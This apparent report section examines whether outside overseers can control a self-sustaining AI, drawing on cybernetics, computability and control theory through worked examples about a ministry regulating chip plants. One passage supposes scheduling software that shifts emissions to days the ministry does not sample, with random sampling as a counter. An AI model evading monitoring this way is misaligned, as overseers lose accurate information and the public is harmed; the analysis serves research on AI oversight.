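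An exchange under *Designing for perpetual control* suggests why premise 3 was left unstated. A reader asked whether "control" meant control by humans or by the machines themselves. Ellen answered that it made no difference, as long as people could set the machine up at the start so that it would never destroy what they wanted to protect. That answer addresses the initial design and leaves out people who keep correcting the machine afterwards.

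### The coupling dilemma

Given premise 3, the overseer faces a dilemma about coupling, the degree to which it and the AI affect each other through information, action or dependence. Suppose the ministry in the solvent example reads one report a year and can only write letters. The ministry and the AI then have little influence on each other, and in Manheim and Homewood's terms the ministry has oversight without control.

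Now suppose the ministry receives live readings from every plant and can close any valve remotely. There are too many readings for its staff to sort, so it uses AI software. The plants rearrange production around the closures, and the ministry rewrites its rules to suit the new arrangement. After ten years, nobody could explain the ministry's decisions without also describing the AI. The ministry needs this close connection to be effective, but the connection makes it part of the system, with the same limits as any other part.

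This is only a dilemma if no degree of coupling in between would work, which we can test with a simple model. Suppose a group of plants warms a river by 1 °C a month. Each month, officials remove a fraction g of the excess heat they measured at the start of the month. If the excess is x degrees one month, it will be (1 − g)x + 1 the next. As long as g is between 0 and 2, the excess settles at 1/g degrees.

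The river ends up 10 °C too warm with weak correction, at g = 0.1, and 2 °C too warm at g = 0.5. At g = 2.5, the officials overcorrect, and the temperature swings grow larger and larger. Starting from zero, the excess is 1 °C after one month, −0.5 after two, 1.75 after three and about −4.2 after six. If the fish can survive a deviation of up to 4 °C, any value of g from 0.25 to just under 2 will keep them alive.

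The officials are part of the feedback loop at every one of these values, but the fish die only when the correction is too weak or too strong, so being in the loop is not what kills them. No value of g works if the plants can warm the river by more than 4 °C within a month, because the first correction then comes too late to save the fish.

The model makes the officials' task easy because it has only one quantity to measure and an AI that never reacts to them. It also covers only coupling through action, while the story about the ministry is persuasive mostly because of *dependence*. The two need not go together, since officials could have strong control over the plants' cooling system and still use their own thermometers, staff and electricity.

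### The observer inside the picture

The idea that observers belong to what they observe is much older than the debate about AI. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took shape in the 1940s around the mathematician Norbert Wiener. A thermostat is a simple feedback system that returns a room to its set point by itself. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019) describes a problem that Wiener raised in several books: more complex feedback systems can escape the control of well-trained operators.

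Premise 3 is close to the idea behind second-order cybernetics, which the physicist Heinz von Foerster called for in the 1970s. First-order cybernetics studies observed systems, while the second-order kind studies the systems that do the observing, so the person who draws a diagram of the system has to appear in it.

For example, suppose the ministry samples the air beside the chip plants on the first Monday of every month. The plants' scheduling software learns to avoid interruptions. Venting on those Mondays tends to bring orders from the ministry, so the software moves the venting to Thursdays. The readings improve but emissions stay the same, and the ministry mistakes the plants' behavior on sampling days for their usual behavior.

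Von Foerster's approach explains the ministry's mistake, which was to leave its own timetable out of its model of the plants. It does not imply that the ministry is helpless, because the ministry could sample on random days. If each day has a one in ten chance of being chosen, thirty days of venting will escape notice about 4 per cent of the time, however well the software understands the ministry. To hide that much venting more reliably, the software would have to learn the dates in advance or tamper with the samples. Second-order cybernetics therefore supports premise 3 much better than premise 4.

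### Safeguards that cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gives a reason to think that an overseer who joins the loop can do harm. In 1984 he argued that some accidents are "normal", meaning that a system's design makes them unavoidable. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises his theory and applies it to AI. According to the theory, accidents are inevitable in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when operators cannot follow them. Coupling is tight when one step follows another with so little slack that a fault spreads before anyone can step in.

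Perrow also argued that safeguards add interactions, because each is one more part that can fail or affect the others. A plant with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs. Adding ten safety devices would increase the number of parts by 10 per cent but the number of pairs by 1,045, or 21 per cent. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, two pressure gauges gave conflicting information. Williams and Yampolskiy cite this case to warn that instruments meant for diagnosing faults can delay the diagnosis when they fail.

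Their account of "bursting" fits premise 3 even more closely. An adaptive controller learns a model of the machine it controls. If the machine runs steadily for a long time, its signals vary too little to keep the model accurate, and the model drifts until the machine suddenly begins to oscillate. The oscillation gives the controller informative data again, so it corrects the model and the machine settles down. Designers could not foresee this failure of the joint system because it appeared only when the controller was running a real machine. An overseer whose understanding of an AI becomes outdated during years without incident could fail in a similar way, although it might not get a harmless oscillation as a warning.

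So oversight can cause accidents, but it may prevent more than it causes. A safeguard that prevents nine accidents out of ten and causes one new accident leaves two instead of ten. Some safeguards also *reduce* coupling in Perrow's sense. A fuse is closely connected to a circuit, but it stops a fault from reaching the rest of the house. An inspector who can isolate one chip plant from the others can likewise stop a failure from spreading through the machine economy, even if she is closely connected to that plant.

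The high-reliability school, which studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, answered Perrow by pointing to complex, hazardous operations that run for long periods without a major accident. Perrow thought organisations faced a trade-off, because central control keeps everyone's actions consistent but tightens coupling, while local control loosens coupling but makes the whole more complex. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, high-reliability organisations escape the trade-off by centralising goals and culture while leaving decisions to people on the spot. The organisational theorist Karl Weick listed their other habits, including redundancy, constant training (often in simulators) and only limited learning by trial and error.

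Williams and Yampolskiy also report that Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two schools by looking at how organisations change over time. Safe organisations slowly drift away from their written procedures, because a good record makes people complacent and shortcuts save effort. Their parts become less coordinated, but nothing happens until an emergency demands close coordination. By then the staff are out of practice, and the kind of accident that Perrow described follows. Shrivastava and colleagues add that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the accident is likely to come long after the system is retired.

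This reconciliation helps both sides. It suggests that overseers can be tightly coupled and reliable for years, and that the danger to them often comes from loosening that coupling. But nobody plans to retire a self-sustaining AI. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen takes the long term to mean more than a thousand years. No high-reliability organisation has a record that long, and none of them supervised a technology that kept redesigning itself.

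### Neither humans nor AI in control

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues against human control without treating the human and the AI as a joint system. People are dangerous to themselves and to each other, so an AI that obeys them may do terrible things on request. An AI that makes the decisions itself avoids this danger but leaves people subject to whatever it decides. Yampolskiy concludes that "neither option provides control and safety".

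He illustrates the range of options with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an instruction, because it has decided that a workout would do them good.

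The two extremes do look bad. According to a summary of the paper by von Wendt and Ellen, the options in between also fail, because each one trades control against safety and guarantees neither. A reader objected that this doesn't support the claim that nothing in between can work, and the objection seems right. The passenger whose car stops on the hard shoulder got what they asked for and is reasonably safe. Yampolskiy would reply that partial safety does not exist where extinction is possible. Extinction either happens or does not, but its probability can be one in ten or one in ten thousand, and even according to the summary, people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts.

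The part of the argument that holds up is its warning about overseers. A minister who can redirect every chip plant could use them against a rival or a neighbouring country, and the more tightly the overseer and the system are coupled, the more damage a bad minister can do. Splitting oversight among an ecologist, a ministry and a separate shutdown authority limits the damage but slows decisions.

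Yampolskiy also considers the most literal form of joint system, a hybrid in which a human and an AI merge. He expects the human brain to become a bottleneck and drop out of joint control, either formally or in practice. *Designing for perpetual control* has an evolutionary version of this argument, in which soft organic parts hinder the machine parts and selection removes them. A reader answered that hybrids often do better than pure systems. For example, today's AI runs its models on graphics chips and the surrounding software on ordinary processors.

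Both predictions that the overseer will be removed assume that parts are kept or dropped according to how they affect performance. Brakes make a car slower, but manufacturers fit them because drivers demand them and the law requires them. An overseer also reduces performance, so its place in the system depends on whether people or competing machines decide what to keep.

### Whether the conclusion follows

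A thermostat and the room it heats form one system. Each affects the other, and the thermostat needs feedback from the room to work, but the thermostat still controls the room. Turning the dial from 18 to 21 degrees warms the room, while opening a window cools the room without moving the dial. Control runs in one direction because the room cannot change the set point. *Engineering a Safer World* suggests drawing a bigger box around closely related systems to get an overview of them, but drawing one around the thermostat and the room would not change which of them sets the temperature.

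The thermostat example shows a gap between premise 4 and the conclusion that a critic of oversight wants. Applied to the joint system, premise 4 implies that the AI and its overseer cannot fully control everything they do together. External oversight requires only that the overseer can keep the AI's effects within the range that humans survive. Both can be true. Otherwise no pilot could control an aircraft and no doctor could treat a patient, since each pair forms a feedback loop.

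A controller can depend heavily on the system it controls. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* analyses a textbook control system, the Watt governor, which regulated the speed of steam engines. The engine spins the governor. As the engine speeds up, weighted balls swing outwards and narrow the steam valve, which slows the engine. The governor gets all its information and motion from the engine and still controls it. But if the belt between them breaks, the balls drop as they would in a slow engine, the valve opens fully and the engine races. The governor can fail in this way because it depends on the engine, but the failure is specific, so an engineer can look for it and guard against it.

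A proponent of the counter-reply can answer that the overseer's own actions may also be lethal. An order to close chip plants, for example, might cut off parts for water treatment. The overseer would then have to control the effects of its own interventions as well as the AI's effects. This does add to the task, but it doesn't make it impossible. Most interventions by a ministry have far smaller effects than the industry it regulates, and the ministry can reverse many of them.

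The definition of a self-sustaining AI also causes trouble for premise 4. *Limits to Control* requires such an AI to manage without humans or any other organic life. A joint system that includes human overseers does not meet this requirement, because it no longer exists if they leave, even though the AI carries on. Results about self-sustaining AI therefore do not automatically apply to the joint system. The machinery makes and replaces the monitors in Ellen's regress and the controls that selection removes, but it does not make human overseers such as ministers.

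Suppose instead that the AI could not run without its overseers, perhaps because people kept the only factory for one essential component. The overseers would be fully part of the system and have a very strong hold on it, but by definition the AI would not be self-sustaining. Ellen's definition identifies the parts of an AI by what it needs to keep going, so an overseer whom the AI does not need remains outside it, however often the two interact.

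The self-sustaining machinery remains, and selection still acts on it. An overseer could also fail to control it, but that would be because of limits on what the overseer could see or do, not because the overseer counts as part of the "system".

### What the overseer might inherit

The counter-reply becomes stronger without premise 3, the claim that overseers become part of the AI. A proponent can argue instead that overseers share the AI's limits of knowledge, speed and independence. These limits come in degrees, so the proponent has to show that at least one is severe enough to let a lethal failure through.

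Every model is incomplete, so the incompleteness of the overseer's model does not by itself show that the overseer would know too little to intervene in time. For that to be true, some lethal effects would have to look harmless in every measurement the overseer could take until it was too late. Theorems about observers and regulators may help settle how likely that is, but only if their assumptions fit a human institution that measures soil, air and water and does not try to predict the AI's every action.

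The overseer is fast enough if it detects a failure and its correction takes effect before the damage is beyond repair. The ministry can be much slower than the AI if soil takes years to die, but not if the AI can make the air unbreathable in a week.

An overseer loses independence when the AI shapes its measurements, goals or power to act. In the thermostat example, the room would be able to turn the dial. A regulator can lose some independence without any AI, as the US aviation authority did when it relied on Boeing's employees to check Boeing's aircraft. The proponent has to show that contact with a self-sustaining AI would reduce the overseer's independence faster than people could restore it.

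An overseer has to stay within all three limits, so a single severe one is enough to make it fail. A ministry with excellent soil surveys and its own power supply would still fail if the damage became permanent before it first met.

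## What an outside observer can know that an inside one cannot

Some limits on what an observer can know arise because the observer is part of the system it observes. This report calls these "insider limits", and an overseer outside the AI can avoid them, at least in principle. Other limits, which this report calls "universal limits", come from the question itself and apply to anyone who tries to answer it.

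Whether an outside overseer can catch a failure that an AI missed depends on why the AI missed it. The overseer may see a failure that the AI missed only because it was examining itself, but not one that no procedure could have found. Critics of AI control often list these two kinds of limit together. For example, Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, sets out five constraints (incompleteness, indeterminacy, incorrigibility, unverifiability and incomputability) without asking which of them an outsider would also face.

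### More states than records

The best-known limit on what an inside observer can know comes from physics. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. A state is a complete description of the system, including the observer, at one moment. The theorem holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change predictably or at random.

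An observer inside a classical system cannot distinguish all of the system's states because it has too little memory. Suppose the system has n bits of memory and the observer uses m of them, where m is smaller than n because the observer is only a part of the system. The system has 2ⁿ possible states, but the observer can hold only 2ᵐ different records, so some states must leave it with the same record, and it cannot tell those states apart. With n = 10 and m = 3, there are 1,024 states and eight records, an average of 128 states per record. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) also explains the limit by saying that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways of varying, than the whole system.

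Taking longer does not help, because an observer that examined the system piece by piece would have to remember the earlier pieces, and its memory is among the m bits. Greater intelligence might change which states share a record, but it cannot increase the number of records. No AI can therefore keep a complete account of its own present state, which firmly supports one part of Ellen's regress of monitors.

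The only advantage of being outside is that an observer can be large enough to have a separate record for each state of the system. With 12 bits, an outside observer has 4,096 records, more than enough for the 1,024 states of the ten-bit system. An outside observer with only five bits has 32 records, each of which has to stand for 32 states on average, so it fails in the same way as the inside observer.

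A human institution would be far too small to distinguish every state of a machine economy. If the ministry in the solvent example surveys 1,000 fields and scores each from 0 to 255, the survey holds 8,000 bits, and a single one-terabyte drive holds a billion times as much. To distinguish every state, the ministry would need at least as much memory as the economy has, and somebody would then have to oversee the ministry's machines.

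An overseer does not need to distinguish every state. If 100 of the 1,024 states are lethal, one bit is enough to separate them from the other 924, provided that the observer has an instrument that responds to exactly this difference. Sorting the states into eight records by the serial number of the newest chip plant would probably leave lethal and harmless states mixed in every record. An ecologist who counts worms has very few records, but they are well suited to judging soil.

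The AI could count worms too, and Breuer's theorem does not rule out an inside observer getting this one bit right. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the AI must miss a lethal failure, and it does not guarantee that an outsider will catch one.

### Checking one's own instruments

Outsiders have a clearer advantage in judging whether an observer is observing correctly. In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts considers an observer that answers yes-or-no questions about a system, where each question has a settled answer. The observer observes a property perfectly if its answer would be right whatever state the system was in. Aerts proves that an observer that perfectly observes one of its own properties cannot also perfectly observe that it does so.

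His proof resembles the liar paradox. A perfect observer must be able to answer either "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is observing perfectly, because a "yes" is uninformative if the instrument would show "yes" regardless. Suppose the observer examines itself and reports that it is not observing perfectly. If the report is right, the observer has just observed perfectly, so it should have reported the opposite.

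A second observer can check the first without running into this paradox. In the solvent example, a thousand copies of the AI's safety software agree because they all use the same wrong half-life, and the ecologist finds the fault from outside. But she cannot certify her own accuracy either. Aerts points out that each new observer faces the same problem, so adding observers never produces certainty.

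Outside observation can still reach a low error rate if the observers' errors are independent, and Aerts allows that real observers may be right with high probability. One part of an AI is also outside another part, so humans are not the only observers with this advantage. Whether human overseers would remain independent is a separate question.

### Once the overseer and the AI interact

The counter-reply held that an overseer who intervenes joins the system, an idea that has a formal version in physics. In *Quantum Measurement Problem and Systems Selfdescription in Operators Algebras Formalism*, an observer counts as part of a larger system if the interaction changes the observer's state too much to ignore. Any overseer who writes down a reading changes state in this sense. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) adds that when an embedded observer interacts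 with an object, both change.

The insider limit therefore does apply to the joint system of overseer and AI. The 12-bit overseer and the 10-bit AI together have 22 bits and 4,194,304 possible states, but the overseer has only 4,096 records and the AI only 1,024, so neither can fully measure the joint system. The overseer still has enough records to distinguish all 1,024 states of the AI alone, provided that measuring does not disturb them too much.

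That is a small loss for most purposes. A pilot can land an aircraft without knowing the state of every neuron in her head. It matters more when the danger lies in the relation between the two parties, as when the plants move their venting to Thursdays because the ministry samples on Mondays. Breuer derives a related corollary, that an observer cannot measure certain quantum correlations between itself and an outside system. This applies to officials and chip plants only by analogy, because the relation between them is not a quantum correlation. Sampling on random days would reveal the change in venting, as would an auditor who watches both parties, and neither method requires knowing the complete joint state.

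David Wolpert's conclusion that no two distinguishable devices can control each other has a counterpart for knowledge. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) analyses devices that observe, predict, remember or control things in a universe that contains them. Roughly, the strongest class of device in the paper can fix another device's set-up and correctly answer any yes-or-no question about its resulting output. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) includes the proposition that no two devices can do this to each other. As with control, the result does not rule out one device doing this to the other, so it favours neither the overseer nor the AI.

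### Questions that no procedure can answer

Universal limits come mainly from computability theory, the study of what step-by-step procedures can compute. In 1936, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

Rice's theorem extends the result from stopping to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as accepting exactly one password. No general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of how a program is written, such as whether it has fewer than a thousand lines, which anyone can check.

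Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021, applied this reasoning to harm. They proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm humans:

1. Suppose that someone has such a procedure, called Harm, which always finishes and always answers correctly.
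2. Take any program T and any input. Write a new program that first runs T on that input in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if T stops, and does no harm if T runs for ever, because it then never reaches its second step.
4. Harm's answer about the new program therefore also reveals whether T stops.
5. But no procedure can reveal that for every T, so Harm cannot exist.

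The proof holds no matter who runs Harm or where, so a ministry that follows written rules faces the same limit as a computer. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation. Officials could use their judgement instead of rules, but nobody has shown that human judgement reliably answers questions that no procedure can.

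The theorem is about all programs, but an overseer usually has to deal with one. For a single program and input, a trivial procedure that prints either "harmful" or "harmless" is always correct. The difficulty is knowing which, and for a particular program somebody may be able to find out. Alfonseca and colleagues get from arbitrary programs to a superintelligent AI by assuming that the AI can simulate any computation on any input. That shows that it *could* run one of the undecidable cases, not that it will. They observe that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that these are not the troublesome ones. They say computability theory cannot answer whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

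Whether a program will do harm is undecidable only when the question has no time limit. An observer can learn whether a program does harm within its first million steps by running an isolated copy for a million steps, provided the observer has the inputs the program would receive. Ellen's suggested period of 500 years is a time limit, so the harm theorem does not strictly apply to it.

In practice the simulation might take far too long to be useful. "Busy beavers" are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. One with only five working states runs for 47,176,870 steps, and Alfonseca and colleagues report that the record holder with six states runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴. When they wrote, about 40 machines with five states remained unresolved. An online collaboration settled those cases in 2024, partly by finding proofs suited to particular machines. An overseer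 examining one AI would have to do roughly the same, and examining a machine economy would be far more work.

### Landry's use of Rice's theorem

Forrest Landry draws a much stronger conclusion from Rice's theorem. In a podcast conversation from the weeks after GPT-4's release (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 183*), he argued that nobody can say in general whether an AI will be even 10 per cent aligned over even ten minutes. In his view, we can't even get an approximate answer and then improve it.

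Landry mentioned that engineers build bridges with a margin of safety. Jim Rutt, the host, objected that engineers cannot guarantee a bridge will survive every earthquake or wind, but they can reduce the risk until it is safe enough to use. Landry answered that engineers have models of stress and load whose predictions converge on what the bridge does, and that no such models exist for AI. Rutt then suggested sending a language model a million test inputs and studying the statistics of its answers. Landry agreed that this made sense up to a point. But an AI's outputs can become its later inputs, for instance when people publish a chatbot's answers and developers train the next version on them. Statistics from before this loop forms may not describe the system afterwards, and nobody knows in advance which measurements would reveal the change.

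Rutt is right that Rice's theorem rules out only a method that is correct about every possible program, not one that is correct about 99 per cent of the programs people actually build. Landry's ten-minute case is a particularly poor example, because the answer for a fixed period is computable in principle. Landry's point about feedback is much better, and it raises a practical engineering concern that doesn't depend on the theorem. But it rests on how much a particular kind of system changes, so it needs evidence about those systems.

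### Permitting only what one can verify

An overseer can also avoid the theorem by not classifying every program. A regulator can license the programs it can prove safe and refuse the rest, including many harmless ones whose safety it cannot prove.

An outside observer can easily verify a small, fixed program. Yampolskiy (2020) accepts in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that people can verify and fully control a static program that plays noughts and crosses. A valve controller with 20 bits of memory has 1,048,576 states, which a computer can check in about one second at a million states a second. With 60 bits, the same check would take about 36,500 years. Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, can sometimes avoid this growth by reasoning about many states together. Engineers have applied it to safety-critical tasks such as train scheduling.

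Alfonseca and colleagues reject this solution for superintelligence. They argue that such a machine would use a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input, and that people would want these capabilities because they hope for help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. This gives a society a reason not to limit itself to programs it can verify, but it could still choose to do so and give up the benefits.

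Self-modification is a more serious objection. If a licensed program rewrites itself, the proof covers only the old version. Yampolskiy treats recursively self-improving superintelligence, which keeps making itself more capable, as the hardest variant of the control problem and the likely worst case. A self-sustaining AI would also constantly rewrite code and redesign hardware.

The overseer could respond by requiring a proof of safety for each proposed modification, with a fixed checker rejecting any that lacked one. Every later version would then stay within the verified class.

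Haider gives a logical reason why an AI could not do this for itself. She imagines Deep Thought 1.0, an AI that must design a more powerful successor but acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness (that whatever it proves is true). So Deep Thought 1.0 cannot prove that it can trust a successor that reasons with the same system or a stronger one.

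But this limit applies mostly to an inside observer. As Aerts notes in passing, a stronger formal system can sometimes settle whether a weaker one is consistent, though not whether it is consistent itself. An outside checker with stronger axioms might therefore be able to vouch for the AI's reasoning. It could no longer do so if the AI adopted axioms stronger than the checker's, though the checker could refuse such a change. Haider recommends accepting a small error rate instead of requiring overseers to be certain, and concentrating on detecting and limiting harmful behaviour.

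Another weakness of verification, unrelated to self-modification, is that a proof only compares a program with a specification. The AI in the solvent example could validly prove that it keeps the calculated amount of solvent below 100 grams per hectare, but the fields would still die because the half-life in the calculation was wrong, so somebody would still have to check the soil. The checker also needs the power to stop machines that modify themselves without permission, which a proof can't provide. Ellen would add that an AI confined to verifiable changes might be too rigid to sustain itself, in which case the overseer would have succeeded by preventing a self-sustaining AI from existing.

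### How much an overseer has to model

The cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby gave a famous answer to the question of how much knowledge is enough if complete knowledge is out of reach. It is the title of their 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Taken at face value, it would require the ministry to contain something like a working copy of the machine economy.

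Their theorem is more modest. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates it as the claim that the *simplest* optimal regulators must be homomorphic images of the system. Roughly, this means that such a regulator's behaviour is a simplified version of the system's, in which several system states may correspond to one regulator state. The original setting assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. "Optimal" here means that the regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, so a policy that reliably killed every worm would count as optimal.

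Suppose the plants can run in four modes, and the fields stay healthy if the ministry opens the northern vents in modes 1 and 2 and the southern vents in modes 3 and 4. The simplest good ministry follows exactly that rule, which counts as a model of the plants even though it only distinguishes the first two modes from the last two. Now suppose the eastern vents would work just as well in mode 1, and another ministry tosses a coin between north and east whenever that mode occurs. Its fields are just as healthy, but the plants' mode no longer determines its action, so it is not a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. The paper's title makes a claim about every good regulator, which would include this ministry, but the theorem applies only to the simplest ones.

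Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the claim by changing what "model" means. They treat a regulator and its environment as a coupled pair and choose a "good set" of joint states. The regulator is good if the good set contains a non-empty collection of states that the pair never leaves once inside. They prove that an observer can interpret every such regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as readings arrive. The result holds even if the regulator sees only part of its environment, but the proof is for deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

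For example, suppose the solvent in the soil rises by 20 grams per hectare each month the ministry permits its use and falls by 20 each month it is banned. Organisms start to die at 100. The ministry's only test detects whether the level has reached 60. If it has, the ministry bans the solvent for the next month; otherwise, it permits it. If the soil starts clean, the level goes 0, 20, 40, 60, 40, 60 and so on. The ministry and the soil stay within four joint states: permission at 0, 20 or 40, and a ban at 60.

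In Virgo and colleagues' terms, the ministry "believes" that the level is 0, 20 or 40 whenever it permits the solvent, and 60 whenever it imposes a ban. Its memory is one bit. It does not know how chip plants work, but it keeps the soil alive as long as they behave this way. It is also fully part of a feedback loop with them.

The model can be even emptier than that. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which holds a door open without sensing or remembering anything. Under their theorem, an observer can say the doorstop has beliefs about the door, but the interpretation is trivial because those beliefs never change. A detective is at the other extreme and has to keep revising beliefs as clues come in. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should always start by building a model, because some tasks are closer to the doorstop's.

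In *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, Rudnick (2019) makes the more extreme claim that anyone who limits a superintelligent AI must be at least as intelligent as it is. Yet he concedes that a parasitic fungus can make an ant climb a plant and bite a leaf, apparently by acting on its muscles instead of its brain. The fungus succeeds because it needs so little from the ant. Rudnick avoids this counterexample by restricting his premise to superintelligences, but the restriction doesn't explain why they should be an exception.

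An overseer therefore has to model only the differences that call for different actions, but a self-sustaining AI may still have a great many of them. Suppose the plants in the last example adopt a process that adds 60 grams a month, when the level is 40 and the ministry has just permitted the solvent. The soil then reaches 100 before the next reading. The one-bit ministry was good only for the old plants. To be good for machinery that redesigns itself, it would have to keep the pair within the good set under every design the machinery might reach.

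Premise 5 is close to the claim that no overseer could do that. The theorem of Virgo and colleagues does not settle the matter, because it assumes a working regulator and shows that it has a model, but does not establish when such a regulator exists. A fixed limit on the AI's total energy supply would be more like the doorstop, since it could cap waste heat without anyone knowing what the machines were doing, provided the limit held. Finding which of forty new processes is at fault, by contrast, takes investigation. How many different responses the overseer needs, and how quickly, depends on the variety and speed of the disturbances.

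| Limit | Does being outside help? | Under what condition? |
|---|---|---|
| A part cannot record every state of the whole | Yes, in principle | The overseer has at least as many records as the AI has states; a smaller overseer has to sort states by what matters for survival |
| An observer cannot certify its own accuracy | Yes | Someone else also checks the overseer, and their errors are independent |
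| Neither party can fully measure the joint system | Not for the overseer, though a third party might do better | Seldom matters unless the danger lies in how the AI responds to the overseer |
| Two devices cannot each have the strongest hold on the other | Only for one of them | The overseer, and not the AI, has that hold |
| No general procedure decides whether every program is harmful | No | The overseer can refuse programs that it cannot verify, and can enforce the refusal |
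| A formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness | Yes | The outside checker reasons with a stronger system than the AI does |
| A regulator has to distinguish situations that need different actions | Only if it gives the overseer better measurements | The distinctions are few enough to track, and remain the right ones as the AI changes |

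## How much information and speed an overseer needs

Steering an AI means continually correcting it while it runs to keep it within bounds. To do this, an overseer needs a suitable response to each disturbance, enough information to choose that response, and a short enough delay before it takes effect. Mathematicians have found the exact minimum requirements for all three in simplified systems. These requirements bear directly on premise 5, the claim that a self-sustaining AI needs more control than any system can supply, because they show how much control is necessary.

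### Enough different responses

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) treats regulation as a game in which one player chooses a disturbance, the regulator sees it and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome. Suppose chip plants warm a river by 0, 1, 2 or 3 °C on any given day, and the overseer's only tool is a cooler that removes 2 °C when on. The table's entries show how far the river ends up from its normal temperature.

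| Warming by the plants | Cooler off | Cooler on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0 °C | −2 °C |
| 1 °C | +1 °C | −1 °C |
| 2 °C | +2 °C | 0 °C |
| 3 °C | +3 °C | +1 °C |

The overseer's best policy is to switch the cooler on when the warming is 2 or 3 °C. Under this policy, the river ends each day at its normal temperature or 1 °C above it. No policy can produce the same temperature every day, because the cooler would need four settings, one for each amount of warming.

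Ashby's law of requisite variety generalizes this result. It assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, so no entry appears twice in the same column. Each response can then turn at most one disturbance into any given outcome. With c responses, at most c disturbances can end in the same outcome, so r disturbances leave at least r/c different outcomes. In the river table, this minimum is 4/2 = 2. Ashby usually measures variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction, so the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

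The law is a fact about tables, and Ashby notes that no new device or discovery can overturn it. Intelligence may help an overseer invent another response, but no overseer can reduce the number of outcomes below r/c with the responses it already has. The same limit applies to the AI's internal controls, so an external overseer is no worse off in this respect.

Overseers can usually accept more than one outcome. If the fish tolerate 1 °C of warming, the one cooler is enough. An overseer who faces r disturbances and can accept s different outcomes needs at least r/s responses, so one who faces a million disturbances and can accept a thousand outcomes needs at least a thousand responses.

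Even that number depends on an assumption that often fails, and Ashby himself relaxes it. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to r/(kc). He contrasts a fencer, who has to meet each thrust with the right parry, with a tortoise, whose shell reduces many different blows to a negligible bump. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn call this effect buffering. They warn that a popular version of the law, that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, is false in general. A bacterium copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

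Overseers benefit from buffering too. A thousand different faults in the chip plants may all end in the same vapour leak, and the ministry can respond to each by ordering the plants back to the old solvent. A general stop might cover still more faults, provided that stopping is safe. Requisite variety therefore implies that the overseer needs new responses whenever the AI causes harms that the old ones cannot reduce to something survivable, but not that the overseer has to be as complex as the AI. A self-sustaining AI that keeps changing its own designs might cause such harms often, but we can't work out how often from Ashby's law.

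Responses are also useless without information about which one to choose. Ashby concludes that a regulator's capacity cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. Together they deliver 576,000 bits a day, about 6 per cent of the 10 million that complete regulation would take. Better spies would not close the gap, because he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. In practice, a general wins battles without answering every manoeuvre, since most of them make no difference to the result. But an overseer for whom every difference matters has to respond to them all, and the exercise shows how far short its capacity can fall.

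### Enough information per second

Ashby's game doesn't account for how long the overseer takes to decide, but many dangers grow during that time. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate at which the overseer must receive information to keep such a danger in check.

Suppose a chemical reactor drifts from its set temperature, and any drift doubles every hour unless someone corrects it. The overseer knows the drift to within a range 2 °C wide. An hour later the range is 4 °C wide, because every possible drift has doubled. One bit of information, whether the temperature is in the upper or lower half of the range, cuts it back to 2 °C. If the overseer gets less than one bit an hour, the range keeps growing, and no single correction can suit every temperature in it.

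A deviation that doubles every T seconds therefore needs at least 1/T bits per second of corrective information. For linear systems, in which deviations grow in proportion to their size, the general minimum is the sum of the growth rates of all the unstable deviations, divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2 (Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues, *Time-triggering versus event-triggering control over communication channels*, 2017). The minimum does not depend on how the overseer organises the feedback or how long messages take to arrive, as *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (2016) points out for a single deviation.

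Holding a deviation steady requires the fewest bits. Halving each deviation in the time it would otherwise take to double requires twice as many, according to the formula in Khojasteh and colleagues' paper.

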